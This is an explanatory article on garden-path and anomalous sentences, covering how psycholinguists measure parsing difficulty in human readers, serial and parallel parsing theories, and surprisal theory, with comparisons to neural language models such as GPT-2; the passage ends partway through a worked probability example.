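# Garden-path and anomalous sentences as a test of parsing in humans and neural language models

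## What are garden-path and anomalous sentences, and how is their difficulty measured?

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose beginning favours an analysis that a later word rules out. The standard example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which the American psychologist Thomas Bever published in 1970. Most readers at first take it for a mistake. The name comes from the idiom "to lead someone up the garden path", meaning to deceive them. Psycholinguists, who study how the mind handles language, have used such sentences since the 1970s to find out how people build sentence structure word by word. They have used anomalous sentences, in which a word breaks the meaning or the grammar, for the same purpose. Since about 2018 researchers have also tested neural language models, the technology behind chatbots, on both kinds of sentence and compared the results with those from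 people.

A reader who takes the horse sentence one word at a time first meets "the horse", a noun phrase that is probably the subject. "Raced" can then be the main verb in the past tense, so that the horse is doing the racing, or a passive participle, as in "the horse that was raced". In the second case, someone raced the horse, and the words about racing specify which horse the writer means. English lets a writer omit "that was", which leaves a reduced relative clause. "Past the barn" fits both readings. Readers prefer the first, so at "barn" they seem to have a finished sentence. The next word, "fell", is a second verb that doesn't fit this reading. The whole sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell down.

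Each of the two analyses is a parse, an account of how the words group together and what role each one plays. "Fell" is the disambiguating word, because it rules out the parse that readers had favoured until then. Giving up or repairing that parse is called reanalysis. To isolate the difficulty of reanalysis, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) compares Bever's sentence with the control "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "fell" in Bever's sentence compared with the control.

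A garden path requires a temporary ambiguity, a strong preference for one parse, and a later word that rules out that parse. The ambiguity alone is not enough. The linguist Arnold Zwicky (2001), in *dialect in novels*, a message to a mailing list, pointed out that sentences whose openings allow very different continuations are everywhere. "The children have" can continue with "a dog", where "have" is a main verb, or with "eaten", where it is an auxiliary, and nobody stumbles over either.

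### The three standard ambiguities

Experiments need many sentences with the same structure, each with a control, and work on English has concentrated on three constructions. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) wrote 24 sets of sentences. Within each set, all three constructions share the disambiguating word and the two words after it. In the set below, the disambiguating word is "remained".

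| Ambiguity | Garden-path sentence | Unambiguous control |
|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm |
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm |

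In the NP/Z sentence, "the lamb" looks like the object of "attacked" but is the subject of the next clause. The label refers to what may follow the verb, either a noun phrase (NP) or nothing (Z, for zero). In the NP/S sentence, "the lamb" looks like what the girl found, but she found out something about the lamb, and the verb's complement is a whole embedded sentence (S). The MV/RR (main verb/reduced relative) ambiguity is the one in Bever's horse sentence. Here the girl seems to be feeding a lamb, but someone has fed lamb to her. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, show the two parses by substituting a verb whose past tense and participle differ. "The girl given the lamb was upset" is grammatical, but "The girl gave the lamb was upset" is not. "Fed" is both the past tense and the participle, so the reader can mistake one for the other.

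Matching the last words matters because long and rare words take longer to read in any structure. With "remained" in every version, a difference in reading time cannot come from the word itself. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus of American English to check that each ambiguous verb occurs in the less common structure without the helpful extra words. For NP/Z verbs, this meant finding the verb without an object and without a comma after its clause, as in "Before the cousins moved it was a different story". This check partly addresses the worry that readers may simply be reacting to a punctuation error. Huang and colleagues also had people rate the plausibility of the unambiguous versions on a seven-point scale, and revised the items until the average in every condition was above five. Slow reading of "remained" should then reflect difficulty in parsing the sentence rather than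 an implausible meaning.

### Anomalous sentences

In an anomalous sentence, no alternative parse makes the offending word acceptable. A semantic anomaly is a violation of meaning, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks", which Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard used in a 1980 brain-recording study. The sentence is grammatical, but socks are not something to spread on bread. A syntactic anomaly breaks the grammar but may leave the intended meaning clear, as in an example from Huang and colleagues: "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately." The control sentence has "the doctor stops".

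Huang and colleagues adapted their agreement errors from their NP/Z sentences. One of the garden-path sentences is "After the woman moved the mail disappeared mysteriously from the delivery system", and one of the agreement errors is "When the magician moves, the cards disappears mysteriously from his assistant's hand". In both, a form of "disappear" is very unlikely given the words before it. Readers can recover in the first sentence by taking "the mail" as the subject of "disappeared" instead of the object of "moved", but no regrouping makes the second grammatical. If people slow down at both verbs, part of the slowing may be a reaction to the improbable word, and any extra slowing in the first sentence may come from the repair.

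The best-known anomalous sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", predates both of these literatures. The linguist Noam Chomsky published it in 1957 together with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Chomsky observed that they read it with normal sentence intonation and remember it easily, while they read the reversed string as a list of unrelated words. He concluded that a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful, and that grammaticality is not a matter of statistics. Presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, so he argued that any statistical model would reject both on the same grounds.

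The second conclusion was premature. In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text, and it gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. A model can generalise from the kinds of words that tend to follow one another even when the particular pairs are new. Pereira's result does not show that such a model would rank every grammatical sentence above every ungrammatical one.

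### Why sentences that go wrong are informative

Most sentences reveal little about the parser, the part of the mind that works out sentence structure. Suppose one reader of "The girl fed the lamb" commits to a single parse at "fed", while another keeps both parses, giving more weight to the likelier one. If the sentence ends at "lamb", both readers arrive at the same meaning, probably at about the same speed. If "remained" follows, the first reader has to go back and rebuild the parse, while the second only has to shift weight from one parse to the other. Theories of parsing that make the same predictions about easy sentences can therefore make different predictions about hard ones.

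Huang and colleagues point out that newspaper articles and stories consist mainly of simple structures, and that the few difficult sentences in them hardly affect how well a theory fits the reading times overall. A theory could therefore be badly wrong about reduced relative clauses and still fit the reading times for a novel well. Experiments can target difficult constructions directly, but results from three English constructions don't establish how people read in general. The test sentences are also odd, and readers may come to expect tricks, so researchers usually mix in ordinary filler sentences. In the study by Huang and colleagues, each participant read 40 fillers among 52 experimental sentences, with only four from any one condition, because people get used to a construction if they see it often.

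### Measuring difficulty in people

Self-paced reading is the cheapest way to get a reading time for every word. The sentence first appears as rows of dashes. A key press uncovers the first word, the next press covers it and uncovers the second, and a computer records the time between presses. Just, Carpenter and Woolley (1982), in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension*, introduced this "moving window" after trying a simpler version that left earlier words on the screen. Some of their participants had pressed the button three or four times quickly and then read all the new words together, so the intervals no longer corresponded to single words.

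Just and colleagues compared the new method with eye movements from an earlier experiment on the same scientific texts. Under both methods people slowed down on long words, rare words and the ends of sentences, and the average times for individual words correlated at 0.57. But readers who pressed a button took about 462 milliseconds per word, against 239 in the eye-movement study. Part of the gap arises because people reading normally looked directly at only 39 per cent of function words such as "the" and "of", whereas those pressing a button had to uncover every one.

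The difficulty that one word causes often shows up on the words after it, an effect called spillover. Just and colleagues found none in their moving-window data, but they had only ten readers and tested only whether a word's length, frequency or novelty affected the next words. They suspected that more complex processes might spill over, and in garden-path sentences they do. According to Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, the largest effects in the data of Huang and colleagues are on the word right after the disambiguating word. Experimenters therefore analyse "relatively" and "calm" as well as "remained".

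Self-paced reading is easy to run over the internet, so Huang and colleagues could collect data from 2,000 people, with 220 to 440 readers for each item. That is enough to measure the effect for a single sentence as well as for a construction. But readers cannot look back, which many want to do at "remained". The single time recorded before each key press also includes recognising the word, fitting it into the sentence, noticing a problem and trying to fix it.

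Eye tracking separates some of these. The whole sentence is on the screen, and a camera follows the reader's eyes, which rest on one point for a moment (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). A backward jump to an earlier word is a regression. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded 368 people and took four measures at each word:

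- forward reading time, the time spent on a word at the first visit when the eyes then move on to the right;
- regressions out, the share of first visits that end with a jump to the left;
- regressive gaze duration, the time spent on the word before such a jump;
- regressive go-past time, which adds all the rereading until the eyes finally get beyond the word.

Researchers usually interpret the first measure as the effort of reading a word that gives no trouble, and the others as signs that the reader failed to fit the word into what came before. This interpretation depends on a theory of what the reader was doing, because a regression shows only where the eyes went and for how long. The method also needs a laboratory and a participant who sits still, so samples are generally smaller than in online studies.

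Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage with electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single word is too small to distinguish from other brain activity, so experimenters average over many sentences of the same type, aligned at the moment the critical word appears. The timing is precise to a few milliseconds. EEG can also distinguish between kinds of difficulty, which reading times cannot. The N400, a negative-going response about 400 milliseconds after a word, and the P600, a positive-going response from about 600 milliseconds, differ in how they respond to different sorts of problem. However, EEG can locate the source of a signal in the brain only roughly. In most EEG experiments, words also appear one at a time at a fixed rate, so readers cannot slow down or go back when they have difficulty.

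These methods measure reading as it happens. For acceptability ratings, people first read a sentence and then rate how natural or grammatical it seems, often on a scale from one to seven. Ratings are quick to collect and work well for outright violations, but they do not show at which word the difficulty began, and a low rating can have several causes. For example, someone who never finds the correct parse of the horse sentence may rate it as low as a sentence with a real grammatical error.

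Experimenters ask comprehension questions to find out what the reader finally understood, which none of the measures above establishes. After the NP/Z sentence in the table, for example, they might ask "Did the girl attack the lamb?" The sentence does not say that she did, so a "yes" may be a sign of lingering misinterpretation, in which the reader still believes the first, wrong reading after a later word has ruled it out. It may also be a sensible guess, since a girl who attacks while a lamb stays calm may well be attacking the lamb. Experimenters get a baseline for such guesses by asking the same question after the control sentence, where the comma blocks the wrong parse.

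### What a language model does, and what can be read off it

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are large systems of adjustable numbers. In training, the network is given no rules of grammar. It repeatedly predicts words in a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little each time to make the actual word more probable.

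Most language models work from left to right. Given "The girl fed the lamb", such a model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, with higher probabilities for "some" and "and" than for "remained". The model used most often in this research is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but Yoshida and colleagues cite earlier findings that models about the size of its smallest version match human reading times best.

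Other models use the words on both sides. BERT, which Google published in 2018, learned by filling in words hidden in the middle of texts. This makes it less suitable as a model of a human reader. When BERT computes a probability for a hidden "fed" in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", its input already includes "remained", so there is no stage at which the evidence favours the wrong parse. An experimenter can cut the sentence off after "lamb", but BERT learned from text with context on both sides. A left-to-right model is therefore the natural choice for studying word-by-word difficulty, though two-sided models are still useful for studying how a network represents a complete sentence.

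The commonest measurement is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

With base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, a word that is certain has 0, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. As an invented example, if a model assigns "remained" a probability of 1/32 in the control sentence and 1/512 in the garden-path sentence, the surprisals are 5 and 9 bits, and the model's garden-path effect is the difference, 4 bits. Surprisal theory is the hypothesis that a word's difficulty for a human reader is proportional to its surprisal.

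Before such models were available, researchers estimated how predictable a word was with the cloze task, in which people see the beginning of a sentence and write down the next word. The share who write a given word is its estimated probability. This works for likely words but fails for unlikely ones, because no panel of realistic size can distinguish a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.001. Disambiguating words in garden-path sentences tend to be improbable, and small differences between low probabilities can be large on a logarithmic scale. As Yoshida and colleagues note, the step from 0.0001 to 0.0099 is as large on that scale as the step from 0.01 to 0.99; each multiplies the probability by 99, or about 6.6 bits. A language model can estimate the probability of any word, but its estimates reflect the text it learned from, and researchers dispute whether they are close enough to a human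 reader's expectations.

Researchers can also ask a model comprehension questions and compare its answers with people's. The conditions differ, however, because many current models can use every earlier word of the sentence while answering, whereas a person in a self-paced reading experiment must rely on memory. The wording of the question can also affect the answer.

A model also has internal states, long lists of numbers that it computes for each word as it makes its prediction, and an experimenter can inspect all of them. The experimenter can train a small classifier on these numbers to test whether they contain information about, say, the subject of "remained", or change some of the numbers and observe whether the predictions change. The second method is a stronger test because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Researchers cannot inspect or change a human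 reader's brain activity at this level of detail.

Researchers use the word "parser" loosely when they apply it to language models. A parser in the strict sense builds an explicit analysis of a sentence, and some neural models do this. A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) predicts words together with a parse tree, so an experimenter can list its candidate parses at "lamb". GPT-2 produces only probabilities for words. Any syntax it learned in training is implicit in its internal states, which makes it hard, as Timkey, Dillon and Linzen note, to tell which interpretations it represents. If its surprisal at "remained" falls when a comma follows "attacked", the comma has changed its predictions as a change of parse would, but surprisal alone cannot show whether the network contains anything that should be called a parse.

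## How do people choose a structure, and how do they recover from a wrong one?

People start to parse a sentence long before it ends, which is why "remained" causes special trouble in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". Theories of the human parser differ on what guides the first choice of a parse and whether readers keep any other parse in reserve. They also differ on whether a reader who has gone wrong repairs the old parse or goes back to the words and builds a new one.

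### One parse at a time

*The sausage machine* (Frazier and Fodor, 1978) proposed that people parse in two stages. The first packs about six words at a time into phrases, and the second joins these phrases into a sentence. In Lyn Frazier's later work, a syntactic stage builds a parse and a later stage checks whether it makes sense. Both versions are serial, meaning that the parser follows a single parse until something contradicts it. Psycholinguists call this model the garden-path theory.

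A parser that builds only one parse needs rules for choosing it. Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, tested two:

- Minimal attachment: add new words to the tree with the fewest nodes that the grammar allows. A node is a point in the tree that stands for a word, a phrase or a clause.
- Late closure: where the grammar allows it, add new words to the phrase or clause already under construction.

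Neither rule takes account of what the words mean or how common a structure is.

Minimal attachment applies to the NP/S ambiguity, as in "The city council argued the mayor's position was incorrect". After "argued", the parser can attach "the mayor's position" directly to the verb phrase as an object, or it can add a clause node and make the phrase the subject of an embedded clause. It chooses the object parse because that parse needs fewer nodes. The object parse still works if the next word is "forcefully", but if the next word is "was", the tree has no place for a second verb and the parser has to insert the clause node.

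The rule also explains the horse sentence. If "raced" is the main verb, the parser needs only a verb phrase next to "the horse". If "raced" begins a reduced relative clause, the parser needs a clause node for "raced past the barn" and another noun phrase node to join that clause to "the horse", and the main verb is still to come.

Late closure applies to the NP/Z ambiguity, as in "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him". After "jogs", "a mile" could continue the verb phrase or begin the main clause. Late closure keeps it in the verb phrase. That would have worked if the sentence had continued "this seems like a short distance", with "this" as the new subject, but the next word is "seems", which is left without a subject.

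Frazier and Rayner compared the theory with two rivals. In one, readers build all possible parses at once. In the other, they wait to choose a parse until the ambiguity is resolved. Neither rival, in its simplest form, explains why "a mile seems" should be harder than "a mile this seems". In their eye-tracking experiment, sixteen students read 32 experimental sentences mixed with 72 others. The sentences that violated the two rules took longer to read, and the difference was largest when the ambiguous phrase was long, as in "a mile and a half". In that condition, readers spent 102 milliseconds per letter on the disambiguating words of the NP/Z sentences, compared with 63 in the versions that fitted late closure.

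Readers slowed down as soon as they reached the disambiguating words. In the long NP/Z sentences, the last fixation before those words averaged 236 milliseconds and the first fixation on them averaged 301. In the matching easy sentences, the increase was only from 243 to 260. Readers did not slow down on the ambiguous phrase, which Frazier and Rayner took as evidence that they had not noticed the ambiguity.

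That last inference is weaker than the others. The comparison used earlier words in the same sentences, and Frazier and Rayner acknowledged that unambiguous words in the same position would have made a stronger test. Smooth reading also rules out only those parallel parsers that a second parse would noticeably slow down. The materials were also unusual, since half of the closure sentences strung three clauses together without punctuation, as in "The children were playing football was on television and Granny was knitting". Among the long versions, these sentences produced a difference of 56 milliseconds per letter at the disambiguating words, against 20 for sentences like the one about Jay. The effect was reliable in both types, but the unpunctuated sentences inflate the average.

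### Does meaning steer the first choice?

Frazier's parser is modular, a term from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. It builds its first parse from syntactic information alone and uses knowledge of the world only afterwards. In interactive theories, any kind of information can influence the first choice. Meaning can affect the final interpretation in both accounts, so researchers have to test when that effect begins.

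Rayner, Carlson and Frazier tested this in 1983 with "The spy saw the cop with binoculars" and "The spy saw the cop with a revolver". Minimal attachment links the last phrase to "saw" in both, although a revolver is not used for seeing. Readers ended up with the sensible meaning, but the revolver sentence still slowed them down. In *The Independence of Syntactic Processing*, Ferreira and Clifton (1986) considered the possible reply that general knowledge about revolvers is too loose to guide a parser and that only something closer to grammar could do so. The verb "examine" offers a better test because it requires a subject capable of examining, such as a defendant but not evidence. A parser that uses this fact should immediately take "The evidence examined" as a reduced relative clause and have no trouble with "by the lawyer".

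Sixteen students read such sentences in four versions. The table gives the time in milliseconds per character on the first pass through each region.

| Beginning of the sentence | "examined" | "by the lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant examined by the lawyer | 33.3 | 40.4 |
| The defendant that was examined by the lawyer | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| The evidence examined by the lawyer | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| The evidence that was examined by the lawyer | 30.1 | 30.3 |

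Readers slowed down at "examined" when it followed "The evidence", apparently because they noticed that evidence does not examine things. They then slowed down at "by the lawyer" almost as much as when the sentence began with "The defendant". Ferreira and Clifton concluded that the parser had still analyzed "examined" as the main verb and gave up that analysis only when it reached syntactic evidence against it.

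Trueswell, Tanenhaus and Garnsey (1994), in *Semantic influences on parsing*, attributed the earlier result to its test sentences. In about half of those with inanimate subjects, the noun could still be the subject of an active verb. "The car towed", for instance, could continue with what the car was towing. Trueswell and colleagues wrote new sentences with nouns that could hardly perform the action, and recorded eye movements again. Readers still had trouble with "The defendant examined by the lawyer", but "The evidence examined by the lawyer" gave them little or no more trouble than "The evidence that was examined by the lawyer". Difficulty also varied across sentences with how well the noun suited the roles of performing and undergoing the action.

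The weak items explain much of the conflict between the two studies, but they do not settle the theoretical question. A defender of the modular parser can argue that readers of the new sentences still made the wrong choice, but that a strong clue from meaning let them correct it too quickly for the eye movements to show. The slow reading of "examined" after "The evidence" could also reflect either the detection of an anomaly in a finished parse or a conflict between a common structure and an unsuitable noun while the choice is still open. *The Effect of Plausibility*, by Rayner, Warren and colleagues, describes the data on the timing as indecisive and lists studies on each side, including one by Pickering and Traxler that appears on both lists.

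The surrounding text might also guide the choice. In 1985 Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman pointed out that a phrase like "the editor played the tape", in the sense of "the editor who was played the tape", presupposes several editors, because the relative clause serves to identify one of them. A sentence shown on its own mentions no other editors, so readers have a reason to reject the relative clause reading regardless of how many nodes it requires.

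Ferreira and Clifton tested this with short stories. In one, a reporter runs a tape for one of his editors and shows photos to the other, and the next sentence is "The editor played the tape agreed the story was a big one". Helpful stories had no detectable effect on first-pass reading times. Across the two constructions tested, readers made 0.72 regressions per sentence when a difficult sentence followed a helpful story and 0.58 when it followed a neutral one, compared with about 0.2 for easy sentences. Helpful stories did improve answers to comprehension questions. But there were again only sixteen readers, and for the reduced relatives even the difference between hard and easy sentences was only marginally significant on the first pass. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of context.

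Constraint-based models grew out of such findings and take the interactive view. In these models, each clue, or constraint, adds support to one parse or another as soon as it is available, and the parses compete. The verb supplies many of the clues. In *Thematic Roles in Language Processing*, Tanenhaus, Burgess and colleagues proposed that reading a verb activates all its roles in parallel, and that readers provisionally assign these roles to noun phrases as soon as they can. For "examined", the roles are the examiner and the thing examined. "The evidence" suits only the second role, which supports the relative-clause parse, while the frequency of main verbs after a subject supports the main-verb parse.

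Verbs also differ in how often they occur in each form. John Trueswell compared sentences like "The gourmet picked by the judges did not deserve to win" with versions that had "selected" instead of "picked". Both were harder than an unreduced control, but "selected" caused less trouble. It is more often a passive participle than "picked" is, so readers are more used to seeing it in the form the sentence requires. Because the two sentences have the same structure, minimal attachment alone cannot explain the difference.

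Simple structures also tend to be common, so it is often hard to tell whether readers choose a structure because it is simple or because they have met it often. Engelhardt and Ferreira (2010) looked for a case where the two explanations predict different choices and found one in sentences with "and". In a sample of 113 relevant sentences, "and" joined two clauses in 72 per cent and two noun phrases in 22 per cent. A reader who follows frequency should therefore expect a new clause, whereas minimal attachment favours joining noun phrases because that takes fewer nodes.

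### How many parses does a reader keep?

A parser could also keep several parses and drop the weak ones. Clark and Gibson proposed an early version in *A Parallel Model For Adult Sentence Processing* (1988), in response to Frazier's serial model, and Edward Gibson developed the idea in his 1991 doctoral thesis. In his model, each parse has a memory load, which is increased by, for example, noun phrases that have not yet received a role and roles that no phrase has filled. The parser drops any parse whose load exceeds the lowest by more than a fixed amount.

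Daniel Jurafsky's 1996 model uses probability instead of load. The parser multiplies the probabilities of the structures and verb forms that a parse requires, and drops any parse that is much less probable than the best one. Suppose the limit is a ratio of five to one. Two parses with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 both survive, because their ratio is three to one. At 0.95 and 0.05 the ratio is nineteen to one, and the parser keeps only the first. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen explain that Jurafsky treated the limit as a free parameter to estimate from reading data. In "The horse raced past the barn", the relative-clause parse falls far outside any reasonable limit, partly because it requires "raced" to take an object, and people seldom use the verb that way.

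These models explain why some garden paths are barely noticeable and others defeat the reader. The reader fails when the parser has dropped the right parse before the disambiguating word. A serial parser can produce a similar pattern if it chooses probabilistically, committing to the likelier parse most of the time and to the other parse the rest of the time. In *Against Repair-Based Reanalysis in Sentence Comprehension*, Grodner, Gibson and colleagues (2003) considered the existing evidence compatible with both a probabilistic serial parser and a parallel parser that ranks its parses.

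Sentences that stay ambiguous to the end are one way to tell the models apart. In "The hunter killed the poacher with the rifle", the rifle may belong to either man. If parses compete, readers should be slow on this sentence because nothing ends the competition. Van Gompel, Pickering and Traxler (2001), in *Reanalysis in sentence processing*, tested sentences of this kind in which readers had no initial bias. Readers had more trouble when the meaning ruled out either parse than when both remained possible. A serial parser with fixed rules should have trouble with only one of the outcomes. A serial parser that sometimes chooses one parse and sometimes the other should have trouble with both outcomes, but none when both parses remain possible. The result therefore counts against fixed rules and against models in which evenly matched parses slow each other down, but not against a parallel parser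 that can hold two parses without conflict.

### Repairing the old parse or building a new one

A serial parser that has gone wrong has to locate its mistake. Frazier and Rayner proposed that it could start the sentence again, work backwards through it one decision at a time, or go straight to the likely source of the error. The eye movements best fitted the third option, which they called selective reanalysis. About half of all regressions landed in the ambiguous phrase, and about a third of the total went there directly from the disambiguating words. Readers seldom returned to the beginning unless they had already reached the end, and they showed no sign of working backwards step by step. Sometimes they recovered without looking back, pausing longer on the disambiguating words instead. Mitchell, Shen and Green, in *Does selective reanalysis really play a role in sentence processing?*, questioned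 this interpretation, arguing that a regression might simply give the reader time to think, wherever the eyes land.

Selective reanalysis depends on a useful clue to the error. In "The linguists knew the solution to the problem would not be easy", the words "would not" lack a subject, and a suitable noun phrase comes just before them. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", "fell" also lacks a subject, but the parser has already given every noun phrase a sensible role, and "the barn" cannot be the subject. The mistake came much earlier, when the parser ended the subject after "horse". On this explanation, the reader goes wrong twice, first in choosing a parse and then in searching for the error. Christianson and colleagues (2001) also found that recovery can be partial, with the misinterpretation lingering.

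Most theories of recovery assume that the parser repairs the tree it has. *Structural change and reanalysis difficulty in language comprehension* (Sturt, Pickering and Crocker, 1999) reported what looked like good evidence for this. It compared NP/S sentences such as "The employees understood the contract would be changed very soon" with NP/Z sentences such as "Because the employees negotiated the contract would be changed very soon". The NP/Z sentences caused more difficulty, even though the verbs in each pair were equally likely to take an object and the disambiguating words were identical.

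The explanation is how much of the tree the parser can keep. In the NP/S sentence, "the contract" starts as the object of "understood", directly under its verb phrase. In the correct parse, it is the subject of an embedded clause under that same verb phrase, so the parser only has to insert a clause node between the verb phrase and "the contract". In the NP/Z sentence, the parser has to move "the contract" out of the verb phrase of "negotiated" and into another clause. If the parser edits its existing tree, this move should be harder than the insertion.

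Grodner and colleagues argued that readers recover from a wrong parse using only the operations of ordinary parsing, without a special repair mechanism. Readers either parse some of the words again or switch to a parse they had ranked lower. To attach a new word, a parser has to find one place for it, but to repair a tree, it also has to decide which connection to break and find new places for the pieces that come loose. Even readers who could repair trees would need to be able to parse words afresh, because a wrong parse may contain almost nothing they can reuse, as when they first take "fires" as a noun in "The warehouse fires many employees each spring". Van Dyke and Lewis (2003) also explained recovery without a special repair mechanism, through the retrieval of earlier parts of the sentence from memory.

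Without repair, the NP/S and NP/Z sentences need a different explanation. Grodner and colleagues looked for one in the rhythm people give a sentence when reading silently. The correct parse of an NP/Z sentence has a strong break after the verb, which leaves "Because the employees negotiated" as a short phrase. Readers may prefer phrases of more equal weight and so attach "the contract" to the first one. Neither parse of an NP/S sentence requires such a break.

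They tested this by making the subject longer, as in "Because the employees who initiated the strike negotiated the contract would be changed". The first phrase is now long enough to stand alone, so the correct parse should be easier to reach. A repair mechanism would have to make the same change as before, so the extra difficulty of NP/Z sentences should remain if repair causes it. Fifty-three students did a self-paced reading experiment. With short subjects, the garden-path effect was 64 milliseconds per word in NP/Z sentences and 17 in NP/S sentences, after adjusting for word length. With long subjects, the effects were 34 and 26, and the difference between them was no longer reliable.

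This undermines the argument for repair from NP/Z sentences, though less firmly than the averages suggest. The difference in how longer subjects affected the two constructions fell just short of significance (p = 0.055 across participants and 0.096 across sentences), and Grodner and colleagues acknowledged that a longer subject changes more than the rhythm. Even so, if moving "the contract" out of its verb phrase were difficult in itself, four extra words earlier in the sentence should not have brought the two effects so close together. The more likely reason NP/S sentences are easier is that readers commit less strongly to the wrong parse. The verbs' preferences do not account for this weaker commitment, because the NP/S verbs in this experiment took objects more often than the NP/Z verbs, in 76 per cent of the relevant cases against 61.

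### Predictions about size, timing and frequency

The accounts make different predictions about the garden-path effect.

| Account | Size of the difficulty | Timing | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, with fixed rules | Depends on how hard the error is to find and correct | Starts at the disambiguating word; meaning can only speed up recovery | On nearly every reading of a sentence that goes against the rules |
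| Serial, with a probabilistic choice | A full recovery cost after a wrong choice and none after a right one | Starts at the disambiguating word | On a share of readings that grows with the preference for the wrong parse |
| Constraint-based | Graded, according to how strongly all the clues together favour the wrong parse | Can start earlier, wherever clues conflict | To some degree on every reading |
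| Limited parallel | Small if the right parse survives, large if the parser has dropped it | Mostly at the disambiguating word | On every reading, if the limit is the same each time |

The repair account also predicts that when readers favour the wrong parse equally strongly in two constructions, the one that needs the larger change to the tree should be harder. If readers instead parse the words again, the kind of change should make no difference. If they only shift weight between parses they already have in mind, the difficulty may depend only on how improbable the disambiguating word was, as surprisal theory holds.

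The predictions about frequency are the hardest to test, because experimenters usually report averages. An average effect of 60 milliseconds can mean that every reader slowed by 60 milliseconds at "remained", or that one in five slowed by 300 and the others not at all. A parser that gradually shifts its weight from one parse to another should produce the first pattern, and one that commits to a single parse by chance should produce the second. To tell them apart, researchers need to examine the distribution of individual reading times, which takes many readers for each sentence, as in the recent large datasets.

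## Could the difficulty be nothing more than an unexpected word?

According to surprisal theory, "remained" is hard in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" only because it is improbable there. The theory has no separate process of reanalysis, so an equally improbable word in an unambiguous sentence should be just as hard. The theory comes from separate papers by John Hale and Roger Levy, who reached the same formula from different starting points. Hale measured how many parses a word eliminates, and Levy measured how much it changes a reader's beliefs.

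### Eliminating parses

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, started from a grammar in which every rule has a probability. In one of his grammars, a noun phrase is a determiner plus a noun with a probability of 0.88, and a noun phrase plus a reduced relative clause with a probability of 0.12. Multiplying the probabilities of all the rules in a parse gives the probability of that parse. The sum over all complete parses that begin with the words read so far is the prefix probability. A new word can rule out parses but cannot add any, so the prefix probability falls or stays the same. If readers use each word as soon as they meet it, Hale reasoned, the work of parsing consists in ruling parses out, and the difficulty of a word depends on how far the prefix probability falls:

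surprisal(word) = log₂ (prefix probability before the word / prefix probability after it)

This equals −log₂ P(word | preceding words), because a word's probability in context is the prefix probability after the word divided by the prefix probability before it.

Hale's parser keeps every parse the grammar allows, so it has the correct parse of "The horse raced past the barn fell" from the beginning and discards the others at "fell". Hale wrote a small grammar for this sentence and took the probabilities of the crucial rules from 500 sentences of newspaper text. Surprisal was at most 1 bit at every word before "fell" and 5.9 bits at "fell", where the prefix probability dropped to about a sixtieth of its previous value.

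Hale also found that surprisal at "resigned" was 6.68 bits in the garden-path sentence "The banker told about the buy-back resigned" and 5.88 bits in the control, "The banker who was told about the buy-back resigned". Surprisal was higher in the garden-path sentence, as expected, but only by 0.8 bits. Passive sentences were more probable than active ones in Hale's newspaper sample, which probably made "told" as a passive participle less unexpected than it is for most readers. The size of a predicted effect therefore depends heavily on where the probabilities come from.

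### Changing beliefs

Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, assumed that a reader always has some degree of belief in each possible way to complete and parse the sentence, given the words so far. Each new word changes these beliefs, and Levy proposed that the size of the change determines how difficult the word is.

He measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, divide the new probability of each possibility by its old probability, take the logarithm of the result, and average these logarithms, giving each possibility a weight equal to its new probability. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. In symbols, with T standing for a complete sentence and its parse:

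D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(T) × log₂ (new(T) / old(T))

Levy proved that this divergence equals surprisal. Suppose the next word had probability P. Once this word appears, the sentences that do not continue with it have zero probability, so they drop out of the average. Those that do continue with it had a total probability of P, and their probabilities must now add up to 1. The word fits all of them equally, so each becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/P. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these factors, so it equals log₂(1/P), the word's surprisal.

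The proof requires a reader who keeps every possibility open. Most sentence beginnings have infinitely many continuations, so nobody could list them all, but a parser can represent them implicitly through its partial parses. If it keeps only the most probable parses, the equality holds only approximately. The account makes the further assumption that larger changes of belief take more effort. But a computer can change a probability from 0.05 to 1 as easily as to 0.06. Levy suggested that the brain represents probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger changes in activation use more resources.

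### A garden path in numbers

Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb" a reader gives a weight of 0.95 to the parse in which the girl does the feeding, and 0.05 to the parse in which someone feeds her. Under the first parse, "remained" cannot come next, so its probability is 0. Under the second, let its probability be 0.2, which is unrealistically high for a single verb but keeps the arithmetic simple. Its overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by the reader's belief in each parse:

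P(remained) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

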